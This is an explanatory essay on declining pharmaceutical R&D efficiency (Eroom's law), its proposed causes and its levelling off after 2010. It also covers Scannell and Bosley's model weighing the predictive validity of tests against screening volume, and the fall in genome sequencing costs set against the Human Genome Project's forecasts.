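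Neither count includes the projects that failed, so a method that supplied more drugs could still have the lower success rate. The target-based drugs also include some that were not found by high-throughput screening. Companies do not find antibodies in compound libraries, and chemists can design a small molecule for a target by starting from a substance already known to act on it. The 45 small molecules are therefore an upper limit on the first-in-class drugs that target-based screening supplied in those 15 years, and the true number may be much lower.

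### The case for screening

Most of the managers McGee interviewed in the mid-2000s thought critics were judging screening by a promise that could never have been met. Bruce Koch of Roche described an early vision in which robots would search enormous combinatorial libraries and pick out compounds that needed only "minor tweaking" to become drug candidates. He considered that impossible and thought screening finds weak starting points for chemists to develop. By that standard an ordinary campaign succeeds, but chemists still have to do the slow work of lead optimisation.

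They could also point to a survey in which a consultancy interviewed companies anonymously. It counted 104 molecules from high-throughput screens that were in clinical trials or on the market by October 2005, up from 74 a year earlier. One company had 12 drugs in trials from screens it had run in 1994. The survey relied on the companies' own reports. About 10% of drugs that enter phase I win approval, so if all 104 had been at the start of that phase, roughly ten would have been approved. Some were further along, so the eventual number could well have been higher. Even ten would be more than the two or three drugs that Newman and Cragg credited to combinatorial chemistry, though the two counts use different rules.

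Dasatinib, a leukaemia drug from Bristol-Myers Squibb, shows how hard it is to decide how much credit screening deserves for a drug. The company's chemists made the original compound in 1974 and put it in storage. In 1997 a screening group tested it against a tyrosine kinase, one of a family of proteins that control cell growth. Researchers saw that it might work better against a different kinase and passed it to the cancer group. Chemists changed it considerably before the FDA approved the resulting drug in 2006. The company's staff were sure they would not have noticed the compound without the stored collection and the screen, but they also said the drug depended heavily on other work.

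Some companies had begun to move away from testing every compound in their libraries by then. McGee describes "iterative screening", in which researchers test a small part of the library, use the structures of the hits to predict which other compounds will be hits, test those, and repeat. This can find hits in an existing library with fewer tests, but chemists still have to improve them afterwards.

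Hepatitis C drugs are the best evidence that screening can greatly improve health. The virus grew so poorly in cultured cells that companies had no practical way to test drugs on it, and tests on isolated viral proteins tended to be less predictive, so faster robots would have made little difference. Around 1999 researchers created replicons, shortened viral genomes that copy themselves reliably inside cultured cells. Some carry an added gene for a light-producing protein, so the amount of light shows how much copying is going on. Replicons let companies run high-throughput phenotypic screens. Scannell and colleagues say replicons were critical to discovering most of the first classes of drugs that act directly on the virus, and to improving all of them. These drugs cure the infection quickly, and they replaced a treatment that often failed and that many patients tolerated badly.

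## Why did drug research yield less per dollar as its tools improved?

The first of these hepatitis C drugs reached patients in 2011, after six decades in which each research dollar had yielded fewer and fewer new medicines. Jack Scannell, then an investment analyst, and three colleagues measured this trend in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012). They called it Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. Over those decades, screening compounds, reading DNA and working out protein structures became far cheaper, yet developing a new drug became far more expensive.

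### How the law is calculated

For each year from 1950 to 2010, the 2012 paper divides the number of new drugs the FDA approved by the industry's research and development spending, in billions of inflation-adjusted dollars. The drug count includes new biologics and what the FDA calls new molecular entities, which are drugs with a new active ingredient. The spending figures come from a survey by PhRMA, the main American trade association for drug companies, so they exclude nonmember companies and government-funded research.

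The number of new drugs per dollar of research spending fell about 80-fold in 60 years, halving about every nine and a half years. The decline is usually described as a halving every nine years, which would give a 100-fold fall, the figure Scannell later used in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. On either figure, the number of new drugs per dollar fell by about 7% a year.

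Nearly all of the decline in new drugs per dollar came from research spending, which grew by more than 7% a year after inflation. According to Scannell, the FDA approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year until about 2010, with no downward trend.

A drug approved in 2010 used up money over the previous decade or more, when budgets were smaller, so dividing by 2010 spending seems unfair. The four researchers therefore tried different delays between spending and approval, and the pattern held. If spending grows by 7.6% a year, it was lower by a factor of 1.44 five years earlier. Using the earlier figure raises drugs per dollar by 44% in every year from 1960 to 2010, so the rate of decline stays the same.

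### What a count of drugs leaves out

The law counts every drug equally, whatever it does for patients. FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* has one entry each for Foundayo, an obesity pill; Zycubo, which treats a rare inherited disorder called Menkes disease; and Ambelvist, a contrast agent that makes lesions show up on scans but doesn't treat them. Some entries are hardly new. FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2025* includes Keytruda Qlex, which combines an enzyme with a cancer drug that the agency first approved in 2014.

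Other products are missing from the annual lists. SCI's *The FDA approved these 46 new drugs in 2025* notes that a separate part of the FDA handles vaccines and cell and gene therapies. The lists therefore omit the Covid-19 mRNA vaccines, which Scannell credits with letting billions of people return to normal life.

Counting the years of healthy life that drugs add would be better than counting approvals, but nobody can do it precisely, because doctors take years to learn how best to use a drug and other treatments change in the meantime. Part of the decline also reflects a higher standard for approval, since before 1962 an American company had to show that a drug was safe but not that it worked.

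These faults make the exact figure of 80 unreliable, but they probably did not create the trend. Medical value per dollar would have stayed level only if the average new drug of 2010 did about 80 times as much good as the average new drug of 1950. Scannell thinks most new drugs offer only marginal gains over existing treatment, and he says some historians call 1940 to 1970 a golden age.

### Competition from good old drugs

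The 2012 paper proposes four main causes, the first of which it calls the "better than the Beatles" problem. Songwriters would struggle if everyone could have the Beatles' records for free and never grew tired of them. New drugs face similar competition, because old drugs keep working after their patents expire and copies of them often sell for around a tenth of the branded price. Scannell reports that these copies, called generics, made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90%.

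A good existing treatment also makes a trial more expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two treatments, at the usual level of significance, researchers need about

*n* = 16*σ*² / *d*²

patients in each group, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the results. Suppose *σ* is 15 points of blood pressure. A drug that lowers pressure by 10 points more than a placebo needs 36 patients in each group. One that beats an existing drug by 2 points needs 900. The better the old drug, the smaller the remaining difference is likely to be, and halving the difference quadruples the size of the trial.

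However, the FDA often approves drugs that have beaten only a placebo, and companies still enter crowded fields. In 2026 the agency approved two once-weekly insulins, a cholesterol pill and Baxfendy, a blood-pressure drug for use alongside older ones. Competition from good old drugs also cannot directly explain the poor results in diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, which has none. Scannell argues that the effect there is indirect, because generics took the profit out of the diseases that companies knew how to treat and pushed research towards those where it had always done badly. Nearly all antidepressants, for instance, date from before the early 1990s.

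### Stricter regulators

Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, led the United States to tighten its drug law in 1962. According to the 2012 paper, each later scandal added requirements that regulators rarely removed. More safety studies and larger trials raise the cost of every drug candidate, including those that fail.

The pandemic offers some evidence that the rules matter. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* attributes the speed of Covid-19 research partly to flexible regulators and trial plans agreed in advance. But companies and governments also spent unprecedented sums, so it is unclear how much of the speed came from the rules.

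A single change in the law cannot produce a steady decline over 60 years, so regulation can explain the decline only if regulators kept tightening the rules. They did not always do so. Since 1992, companies have paid the FDA fees that fund faster reviews. The agency also grants "accelerated approval" based on an indirect sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, if the company agrees to confirm the benefit later. Yet the number of drugs per dollar kept falling until about 2010.

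Stricter rules also keep harmful and useless drugs off the market, a benefit that Eroom's law does not measure. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell told Lubroth that he would now rename this cause because the old name seems to blame regulators for wider social expectations. He said few people would want to return to 1950, when doctors treated patients as "experimental material".

### Overspending

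The third proposed cause is a habit of responding to problems by adding staff and money. Drug companies could afford this because their research earned unusually high returns from the 1960s to about 2000, and each had reason to race its rivals to the next big product. In the early 1960s the industry's profits were roughly twice its research spending, but research spending has since overtaken profits.

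Eroom's law already divides by spending, so saying that companies got less per dollar because they spent more comes close to restating the trend, unless one can show that the extra money was wasted. Before 2000, it was not wasted from the shareholders' point of view, because rising sales and prices more than paid for it. A company that expects to sell a drug for ten times as much can sensibly spend far more on finding it. Overspending is a more convincing explanation for the years after 2000, when returns fell and costs continued to rise.

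### The bias towards basic research and brute force

The fourth cause proposed in the 2012 paper is that companies overestimated how much molecular biology and high-throughput screening of large libraries would raise a compound's chances of being safe and effective in people. The main evidence, in Lubroth's summary of the argument, is that the success rate in clinical trials stayed flat for fifty years while the early steps of research became vastly more efficient. Scannell said that about 90% of projects still fail in people, even though nearly all of them presumably worked in earlier tests on cells and mice.

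Scannell's account of an older project suggests that companies lost a way to learn about several properties of a compound at once. In the early 1970s, Brian Warrington, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, worked with the pharmacologist James Black on drugs that reduce stomach acid. As Scannell recalls, the team did some of its testing in live animals, where it could measure acid production, the drug's path through the body and side effects together. Each round was slow, expensive and limited to very few compounds. In the early days of target-based research, chemists instead began by making a compound as potent as possible against an isolated protein. Its other faults appeared in later tests, often too late to correct.

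Companies have little incentive to go back to better tests. If a company pays for a more realistic cancer model and uses it to find a good target, its rivals learn the target when it publishes early trial results, and they can make their own drugs without having paid for the model. A company can protect a new molecule much better, with a patent. Scannell reports that about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials in 2018, based on results from models that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

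Brute force cannot explain the first half of the decline, which began in 1950, because drug companies did not begin high-throughput screening until the 1980s. A flat success rate is also ambiguous. If companies were moving into harder diseases, as the argument about generics implies, the rate should have dropped, and better tools may be the reason it did not. Scannell has changed his emphasis since 2012 and now puts most of the blame on poor tests rather than on large numbers. He told Lubroth that quality and quantity together would be "very powerful".

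### Have the easy targets run out?

Many people would start with a simpler explanation, that researchers found the easy drugs first. In the "Beatles" argument, by contrast, old successes reduce the value of new drugs even if the new ones are no harder to find.

Scannell and his co-authors gave the exhaustion of easy targets less weight than the other causes. Scannell argues that the number of possible compounds is practically infinite and that many plausible targets remain untouched. Researchers can easily think of new treatments to try, even for diseases such as Alzheimer's, but they lack a reliable way to find the few good ones without expensive human trials. The exhaustion theory is also hard to test, because people tend to call a target easy only after someone has made a drug for it.

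These reasons are weaker than they look. A large stock of unused targets does not help if few of them matter in disease, and nobody knows what share do. Scannell's later work also describes a kind of exhaustion. A realistic animal test leads researchers to good drugs, the drugs become cheap generics, and companies then have little reason to use the test again. The diseases left to work on are the ones without good tests. On this view, researchers still have targets to try, but they already have good drugs for many of the diseases in which they could tell a good target from a bad one.

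Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed. Several smaller effects could combine to produce an 80-fold decline, since four causes that each cut research efficiency by a factor of three would together cut it by a factor of 81.

### What the trend shows about parallel methods

Eroom's law does not prove that high-throughput methods failed, because the observed decline does not show what would have happened without them. If drugs per dollar would have halved every seven years without any new tools, they would have fallen 380-fold by 2010 instead of 80-fold. In that case, the tools would have made research almost five times as productive.

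A drug that began in a screen in the mid-1990s would typically have reached the market between about 2007 and 2010, at the end of the series. The law therefore provides little evidence about the screening of that decade and almost none about anything later.

Research spending per approved drug equals spending per drug that enters trials, divided by the share of those drugs that win approval. If that share is 10%, spending $100 million per entrant comes to $1 billion per approval. If the share stays constant, an 80-fold rise in spending per approved drug means an 80-fold rise in spending per entrant. Cheaper screening reduces only one part of that spending, and much of the rest goes to trials. Raising the approval share would have helped more, but even doubling it to 20% would only have halved the cost of an approved drug, and that cost doubled about every nine years.

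The tools may well have helped, perhaps severalfold, without changing the downward trend in drugs per dollar. But the record shows that the larger promises were not met. If the methods of the 1990s had shortened the whole development process to five years, as Richard Sykes of Glaxo Wellcome expected, or greatly raised success in trials, the effect should have been visible by 2010.

### After 2010

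The decline in drugs per dollar stopped around 2010, as Ringel and colleagues reported in *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020). Scannell, a coauthor, described what followed as a modest improvement, but he has since become more cautious, telling Lubroth that the figure has "bumped around flat". Even a flat figure is a large change from the old trend, which would have cut drugs per dollar to a third of the 2010 level after fifteen more years.

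Annual approvals have roughly doubled since 2010. If drugs per dollar stayed flat, research spending must have roughly doubled too. SCI gives 50 approvals for 2021, 37 for 2022, 55 for 2023 and 50 for 2024. The FDA lists 46 for 2025 and had listed 46 for 2026 by 9 October. Laafon's *FDA New Drug List 2026* (2026), an unofficial tracker that its compilers check against the FDA's list, counts 57 by 24 November, more than in any full year since the record of 59 in 2018. One good year is weak evidence of a new trend, because the count varies a lot from year to year.

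BioCentury's *2025 FDA approvals* (2026) found that the number of first-in-class drugs approved in 2025 was the same as in 2024.

Many of the new drugs are for small groups of patients. More than half of the 46 novel drugs that CDER approved in 2025 were for rare diseases (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half for rare diseases*). Three of the 46 treat or prevent attacks of hereditary angioedema, a rare disease that causes sudden swelling. Ringel and colleagues found that the number of eligible patients per new drug had fallen as approvals rose. The number of patients helped per research dollar may therefore have kept falling after the number of drugs per dollar levelled off, although a drug for a rare and fatal disease can greatly help each person who takes it.

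Clinical trials have not become reliably more successful. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), which analysed the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 trials from 2012 to 2023, found that efficiency had stabilised without a sustained recovery, mainly because so many drugs still failed at a late stage. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), from a company that sells data and trial services to the industry, reports that clinical programmes had recently become more productive but that the improvement did not last. Trials took longer overall, and the average gap between trials grew by three months.

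Companies have had more candidates to test. The number of drugs in development rose from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025, then slipped to 22,940, according to counts by the data company Citeline reported in Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* (2026). Part of the drop comes from a change in how Citeline collects its data. The count also includes approved drugs that companies are testing for other diseases, so it overstates the number of new drugs.

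Costs have continued to rise at the largest companies. Deloitte, a consultancy that sells advice to the industry, estimates that bringing a drug to market cost them $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025. Deloitte says the cost "nearly doubled", but its figures show a 2.2-fold increase. American consumer prices rose by roughly half over that period, so the real increase was probably closer to 1.5-fold. This can be consistent with a flat number of drugs per dollar, because Deloitte follows only about 20 large companies and many new drugs come from smaller ones.

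Deloitte also estimates the annual return these companies can expect on their research. It compares the cost of the drugs in late-stage development with forecasts of their sales, so the figures reflect expected rather than actual earnings.

| Year | Expected return | Main influence, according to Deloitte |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 10.1% | Drugs with very large sales |
| 2019 | 1.5% | Higher costs, longer development and lower sales forecasts |
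| 2021 | 6.8% | Covid-19 products in late development |
| 2022 | 1.2% | Those products won approval and left the calculation |
| 2025 | 7.0% | Drugs for obesity, diabetes and Alzheimer's disease |

The partial recovery since 2022 is mostly due to GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone and treat diabetes and obesity. Without them, the return for 2025 would be 2.9%, above the low point of 2022 but far below 2010. The series also changes between editions. Deloitte's *Unlocking R&D productivity* (2018) put the return for 2014 at 5.5%, whereas the later account puts it at 7.2%, so small movements mean little.

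It is unclear why drugs per dollar stopped falling. Scannell credits genetics, which has made it easier to match a disease mechanism with the patients who have it. Researchers can often build a realistic test for a rare disease with a simple genetic cause. The large share of rare-disease drugs among recent approvals fits this explanation. The timing also fits a late contribution from screening, since drugs that began in the large screening campaigns of the late 1990s and 2000s would have reached the market from about 2010 onwards. Total approvals and spending don't show how much genetics and screening each contributed, because a drug for a rare disease may have started as a hit from a screen.

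## When does a better test beat more tests?

Scannell's explanation for why drugs per dollar fell, and later stopped falling, depends largely on how well laboratory tests predict a drug's effects in patients. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) used this idea to model drug research mathematically as a search, so that the benefit of testing more candidates can be compared with the benefit of using a more predictive test.

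### Sorting good candidates from bad

In the model, every candidate has a test score, such as how strongly a compound blocks an enzyme, and a true value, which is how well it would do in patients. Researchers see only the scores and keep the candidates that score highest. Scores and true values each follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them, *ρ*, is the test's predictive validity. If *ρ* is 1, the test ranks candidates exactly as results in patients would, and if *ρ* is 0, selecting by score is no better than selecting at random.

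Call a candidate good if it would succeed in patients. Three fractions then describe how well the researchers choose:

- The true positive rate is the share of all good candidates that they keep.
- The false positive rate is the share of all bad candidates that they keep.
- The positive predictive value is the share of the kept candidates that are good.

Suppose researchers test a million candidates, of which 1,000 are good, and keep the 100 with the highest scores. The table uses positive predictive values that Scannell and colleagues calculated from the model.

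| | *ρ* = 0.4 | *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Good candidates kept | 5 | 10 |
| Bad candidates kept | 95 | 90 |
| True positive rate | 0.5% | 1% |
| False positive rate | 0.0095% | 0.0090% |
| Positive predictive value | 5% | 10% |

Both tests reject more than 99.99% of the bad candidates, but most of the candidates kept are still bad because bad ones outnumber good ones by 999 to 1. The small rise in *ρ* doubles the number of good candidates kept. To get the same result with the weaker test, researchers would have to be about 40 times as selective, testing 40 million candidates to choose 100.

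### How much is a larger search worth?

A simpler version of the model, in which researchers keep only the top scorer, makes the comparison easier to calculate. Measure scores and true values in standard deviations from the average. A candidate with a score of *y* then has an average true value of *ρy*, because part of a high score comes from noise or from features of the test that do not matter in patients. The expected true value of the top scorer among *N* candidates is therefore

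*ρ* · *m*(*N*)

where *m*(*N*) is the expected highest value in *N* random draws from a standard bell curve.

| Candidates tested (*N*) | *m*(*N*) | True value at *ρ* = 0.4 | At *ρ* = 0.5 | At *ρ* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.539 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2.508 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.241 | 1.30 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 3.852 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 100,000 | 4.384 | 1.75 | 2.19 | 2.63 |
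| 1,000,000 | 4.863 | 1.95 | 2.43 | 2.92 |

A laboratory that tests 10,000 candidates at *ρ* = 0.5 can expect a top scorer with a true value of 1.93. If it buys robots and tests a million, but the test that suits the robots has *ρ* = 0.4, it can expect 1.95. The lower validity cancels almost all the benefit of testing a hundred times as many candidates.

Sometimes, however, more tests help more than a better test. If a laboratory tests 100 candidates at *ρ* = 0.5, increasing the number to 1,000 raises the expected value from 1.25 to 1.62, while raising *ρ* to 0.6 gives 1.50. Starting from 1,000 candidates, a tenfold increase and the same rise in *ρ* add almost the same amount, and beyond that the better test adds more. This is because *m*(*N*) rises more and more slowly as *N* grows, while the expected value stays proportional to *ρ*.

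Whether to improve a test or run it on more candidates also depends on the starting value of *ρ*. Raising *ρ* from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the expected value, and a laboratory with 100 candidates would need about two million to get the same gain without improving the test. Going from 10,000 candidates to a million adds only 0.1 to the expected value at *ρ* = 0.1, but it adds 0.9 with an excellent test (*ρ* = 0.9). Scannell and Bosley therefore advise companies to improve a poor test before speeding it up.

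In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors sometimes tested very few compounds, but in people, where validity is close to perfect. According to Drug Target Review, researchers discovered every major class of antidepressant by giving compounds to people and watching the effects. The best of ten candidates at *ρ* = 0.9 has an expected value of 1.39, slightly more than the best of a thousand at 0.4. The same arithmetic favors Domagk's few hundred dyes over modern antibacterial screens, assuming a validity of 0.8 for his mice and 0.2 for isolated proteins. The best of 200 compounds tested in mice then has an expected value of 2.20, compared with 1.06 for the best of ten million tested on proteins.

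### Several tests in a row

Drug companies put candidates through a series of tests, but one strong test can work better than several weaker ones. Scannell and Bosley give an example in which a tenth of all candidates are good and each test passes the top-scoring tenth. With one test at *ρ* = 0.9, researchers screen about 14 candidates for every good one they find. With two tests at 0.7 they screen 33, and with three at 0.6 they screen 70. The candidates that pass the single strong test also include a larger share of good ones.

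Another test helps most if it predicts results in patients but correlates little with the earlier tests, as when researchers measure toxicity as well as potency. It can even do harm if it mostly repeats an earlier test. For example, a compound that kills a line of cancer cells in a dish may also shrink tumours grown from the same cells in mice. That agreement may reassure a company without making success in patients more likely.

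A test that gives the same answer each time can still have low validity. Scannell and colleagues describe tirilazad, a drug for strokes caused by blocked blood vessels. In 19 published animal studies, researchers typically gave it ten minutes after the stroke. In the human trials, which failed, the typical delay was five hours. Repeating the animal studies more often would have measured the effect of treatment at ten minutes more precisely, but almost no patient could be treated that soon.

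### Do good tests put themselves out of use?

Scannell and Bosley use their model to argue that Eroom's law could be partly due to the loss of good tests, which fall out of use once they have led to good drugs. Poor tests stay in use because they haven't led to good drugs, so the average validity of the tests in use can fall even if no individual test gets worse.

Stomach acid is Scannell and colleagues' clearest case. Tests of acid secretion in animals led to two families of effective drugs, the H2 blockers and then the proton pump inhibitors. They cite an analysis of about 10,000 drugs by Shih and colleagues, which found that every proton pump inhibitor developed for duodenal ulcers succeeded. That record overstates what the animal tests achieved, because once the first such drug had worked in patients, rival companies could be fairly confident that the next one would too.

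Cancer researchers used poor tests for decades. From 1955 the US National Cancer Institute screened compounds on two lines of mouse leukaemia cells, and in 1985 it switched to 60 lines of human cancer cells. Such cells grow quickly, as do some blood cancers, which can double in mass every one to four days, whereas some colon cancers take ten weeks or more to double. The resulting drugs cured many patients with childhood leukaemia, Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer but gave little benefit to most people with advanced cancer. Scannell and colleagues say the tests were valid only for the minority of cancers whose biology they reproduced.

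The hepatitis C replicon shows that a better test need not be more lifelike. It is a shortened viral genome without the genes for the structural proteins, so cells carrying it resemble a real infection less than cells infected with the whole virus do. But the earlier cultures produced so little virus that researchers often could not tell new viral RNA from the RNA they had added. Replicons gave a clear signal and kept the machinery that the drugs had to block. Now that the resulting drugs cure the infection, companies have less to gain from another search, as the hypothesis predicts.

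These cases make the hypothesis plausible, but they do not show how much of Eroom's law it explains. Nobody has tracked the average validity of drug tests from 1950 to 2010. The hypothesis also risks circular reasoning, because people tend to call a test good after it has led to a good drug. The theory that researchers found the easy drugs first carries the same risk.

### Can anyone measure predictive validity?

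To measure *ρ* directly, researchers would have to give patients a representative sample of candidate drugs, including those that failed the test. That would be unethical and too expensive. Nearly all the drugs that reach patients scored well on the test, and the correlation within such a narrow group can be much weaker than across all candidates.

Researchers can get a partial answer by testing drugs whose effects in people they already know. In a talk on predictive validity, Scannell showed an example from about 2017 that compared a leading laboratory test for liver damage with the FDA's ranking of how dangerous drugs are to the liver. The correlation was weak. A cut-off strict enough to stop some of the toxic drugs would also have rejected many fairly safe ones and still let other toxic drugs through.

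Even this method cannot easily detect the differences that matter in the model. To have an 80% chance of telling a validity of 0.5 from one of 0.6, researchers would need about 760 drugs per test if each test used a separate set. Only about 1,000 approved drug molecules exist across all diseases. A company could therefore adopt a faster test and lose 0.1 of validity without noticing. That would help explain why the industry made such choices, but it also makes the advice to prefer validity hard to follow.

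Scannell and colleagues recommend using structured expert judgement to assess tests such as animal models. One method compares an animal model with the human disease in eight areas, including genetics, symptoms and response to known drugs. For Alzheimer's disease, they estimate that an expert would need several weeks to adapt the criteria and another week or two to assess each rodent model. This costs little compared with a failed trial, but experts would still have to check whether their ratings matched what later happened in patients. Turning just three such ratings into a reliable formula would require about 70 tests whose quality researchers already knew.

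Scannell and colleagues also estimate that raising validity from 0.5 to 0.6 is worth nearly as much to a large drug company as doubling the profit on each drug. Scannell's consultancy advises firms that sell screening and disease models, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The estimate leaves out the cost of the improvement. A company can run more tests by buying more robots, but for diseases such as Alzheimer's, nobody may know how to make a better test.

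### What if the bell curve is wrong?

Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions and report that the results were often similar but sometimes different. The comparison could change, for example, if scores follow an exponential distribution, which produces more exceptional scores than a bell curve. If the average true value is still *ρ* times the score, the top scorer among 10,000 candidates at *ρ* = 0.5 has an expected value of about 4.4, and the top scorer among a million at *ρ* = 0.4 has about 5.4. The larger search then does better despite its weaker test.

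The model can also err in the other direction. In the model, a higher score always means a higher expected true value, but in a real screen the highest scores often come from compounds that interfere with the measurement, so testing more compounds turns up more extreme artefacts. The model also treats candidates as independent draws, so it overstates the size of a search through ten thousand near-copies of one molecule. The exact trade-off between *N* and *ρ* is therefore uncertain, although under any of these distributions a large search with a worthless test finds something useful only by luck.

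### A million fixed compounds or a thousand chosen ones

The model describes choosing from a fixed list, as in a brute-force screen. Chemists can also use what they learn to make new candidates, which changes how much they can search with a given number of tests.

An often-quoted estimate of the number of possible drug-sized molecules is about 10^60. Other estimates are more than twenty orders of magnitude lower, but even by those, a company library of about a million compounds is a tiny sample. Before the 1990s, a drug project might have made and tested only about 1,000 compounds. Dormán says a traditional chemist made 40 to 50 compounds a year, so 1,000 would have been four or five years' work for a team of five.

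A small example shows how 1,000 compounds can be enough. A molecule with ten positions, each of which can carry any of 20 chemical groups, has 20^10, or about ten trillion, possible versions. If the effect of each group doesn't depend on the groups at the other positions, chemists can try all 20 groups at one position, keep the best and move on to the next. The first position takes 20 compounds and each of the other nine takes 19 new ones, so they find the best version after testing 191 compounds. A random library of a million versions has about a one in ten million chance of containing it.

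Real chemical groups affect one another, so chemists can end up with a molecule that no single change improves, even though a very different one would be much better. They also need a molecule to start from. The chemists who developed the H2 blockers began with histamine, the body's own signal for releasing acid, but many targets have no such starting point. A large library can supply one, or several unrelated ones, which is why companies usually screen first and then iterate as the older projects did.

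Directed iteration depends on predictive validity as much as screening does. If chemists raise a compound's score by six standard deviations over ten rounds, the model predicts an average gain in true value of 4.8 standard deviations at *ρ* = 0.8 but only 1.2 at *ρ* = 0.2. The rounds also have to happen in sequence, so ten rounds with a month-long animal test take ten months, however many compounds the chemists test in each. A quick test on an isolated protein can shorten that to weeks, but with a lower *ρ* the chemists may improve the wrong properties.

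Software that chooses compounds well can reduce the number of rounds of testing, as researchers have measured in self-driving laboratories, but it does not by itself make the test more predictive. Scannell told Lubroth that some early companies combining AI with biology had built their tests around easy data collection rather than human disease. He is more hopeful about companies that start with human data or realistic biology and then use AI to increase throughput.

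## What has cheap genome sequencing done for medicine?

Researchers can get human data from DNA as well as from trials. For example, mutations in the pain channel NaV1.7 gave them a clue to what a drug acting on it would do. To collect many such clues, they needed a cheap way to sequence DNA, that is, to read the order of its four chemical letters, or bases. A human genome, one full set of DNA, has about 3 billion bases. Sequencing one cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, a far steeper drop than the tenfold fall in the cost of screening compounds.

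### From rows of machines to billions of reads

Standard machines cannot read a genome from end to end, so laboratories break the DNA into pieces, read the pieces and use a computer to fit the results together, as the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) explains. The Human Genome Project, the public effort that ran from 1990 to 2003, did this with a method Frederick Sanger had invented in the 1970s. An enzyme copies a piece of DNA many times in a solution that includes a few altered bases, and each of the four kinds carries its own coloured dye. An altered base stops the copying wherever it joins, which produces copies of every length. A machine draws the copies through a hair-thin tube, in which shorter ones travel faster, and uses a laser to read the colours in order as they pass.

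Each tube gives one read of 500 to 600 bases, so genome centres sped up sequencing by filling halls with machines that each ran dozens of tubes. By June 2000, according to the White House's *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England* (2000), the project's laboratories could together read 1,000 bases a second. The laboratories had to read the genome several times because the pieces come from random places. If the reads cover it *c* times on average, the chance of missing any one base is about *e*^(−*c*). Sixfold coverage takes about 208 days at 1,000 bases a second and misses about 0.25% of the genome, or 7 million bases.

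NHGRI's centres switched to a different kind of machine around the start of 2008. In Illumina's version, a laboratory fixes millions of DNA fragments to a glass surface, and an enzyme copies each one in place to form a small cluster. The machine then washes dyed bases over the glass. Each base carries a chemical block, so every strand grows by only one base per cycle. A camera photographs the whole surface, the machine removes the dyes and blocks, and the next cycle begins. The cycles run one after another, but each photograph records a base from every cluster.

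The newer machines' reads are only 75 to 150 bases long, so laboratories need to read each base about thirty times on average. They also need a finished genome to compare the reads with, which the older machines had supplied. According to Complete Genomics (2026), a machine it began shipping in February can produce 48 billion reads of 150 bases in a day. That is about 80,000 times as many bases as the whole Human Genome Project could read in a day in June 2000.

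Until 2022, NHGRI tracked sequencing costs at the centres it funded. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* republishes the series, and DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs* gives the last figure in it. The two most recent prices below come from manufacturers: Illumina's *Leadership perspectives* (2025) and an announcement by Ultima Genomics (2026).

| Date | Cost per human genome | Basis |
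|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000 | about $300 million | First draft, worldwide spending |
| September 2001 | about $95 million | NHGRI estimate |
| 2003 | about $50 million | NHGRI estimate for a second reference genome |
| 2006 | about $14 million | NHGRI estimate for a draft |
| January 2008 | about $3 million | First NHGRI figure with the new machines |
| Mid-2015 | just above $4,000 | NHGRI |
| Late 2015 | under $1,500 | NHGRI |
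| May 2022 | $525 | End of the NHGRI series |
| August 2025 | about $200 | Illumina's price |
| October 2026 | $60 | Ultima Genomics' claim |

From 2001 to 2022, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell about 180,000-fold. If it had halved every two years, as in Moore's law, it would have fallen about 1,300-fold.

These figures leave out work that a doctor needs. NHGRI counts staff, chemicals and machines, but not matching reads to the reference genome or identifying and interpreting variants. Manufacturers' prices usually cover little beyond the chemicals for a run. In August 2026 Human Longevity (2026) began selling a genome with an interpretation for $599, about ten times Ultima's figure.

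### Grading the promises

President Clinton announced the first survey of the genome in June 2000 and predicted that it would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases". Craig Venter, whose company Celera had raced the public project, saw the potential to "reduce the number of cancer deaths to zero during our lifetimes". Neither gave a date, but Francis Collins, who led the public project, listed predictions for 2010 and 2020. Both lists appear in his slides for a 2010 talk, *Perspectives on the Human Genome Project*. The grades below are based on what had happened by the date he gave for each prediction.

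| Forecast | Due | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive genetic tests for a dozen conditions | 2010 | Met | Tests existed, though they predicted most common diseases poorly |
| Ways to reduce the risk for several of these | 2010 | Met | One example is frequent colonoscopy for people at high risk of colon cancer |
| Many primary-care doctors begin to practise genetic medicine | 2010 | Mostly missed | Most patients' care had not changed |
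| Genetic testing of embryos widely available, with fierce debate about its limits | 2010 | Met | Fertility clinics in many rich countries offered it |
| A US ban on genetic discrimination | 2010 | Mostly met | A 2008 law covers health insurance and jobs, but not life insurance |
| Unequal access to genetic medicine | 2010 | Met | Poorer countries had little access |
| Gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and similar diseases | 2020 | Mostly missed | New cholesterol drugs were the main success |
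| Cancer treatment matched to each tumour's molecular fingerprint | 2020 | Partly met | Routine for some cancers only |
| Genetic tests to guide the use of many drugs as standard practice | 2020 | Missed | Few hospitals tested patients before prescribing |
| Diagnosis of mental illness transformed | 2020 | Missed | Psychiatrists still diagnosed by symptoms |
| Evidence that altering inherited DNA could be safe | 2020 | Missed | Editing embryos still caused unintended changes |

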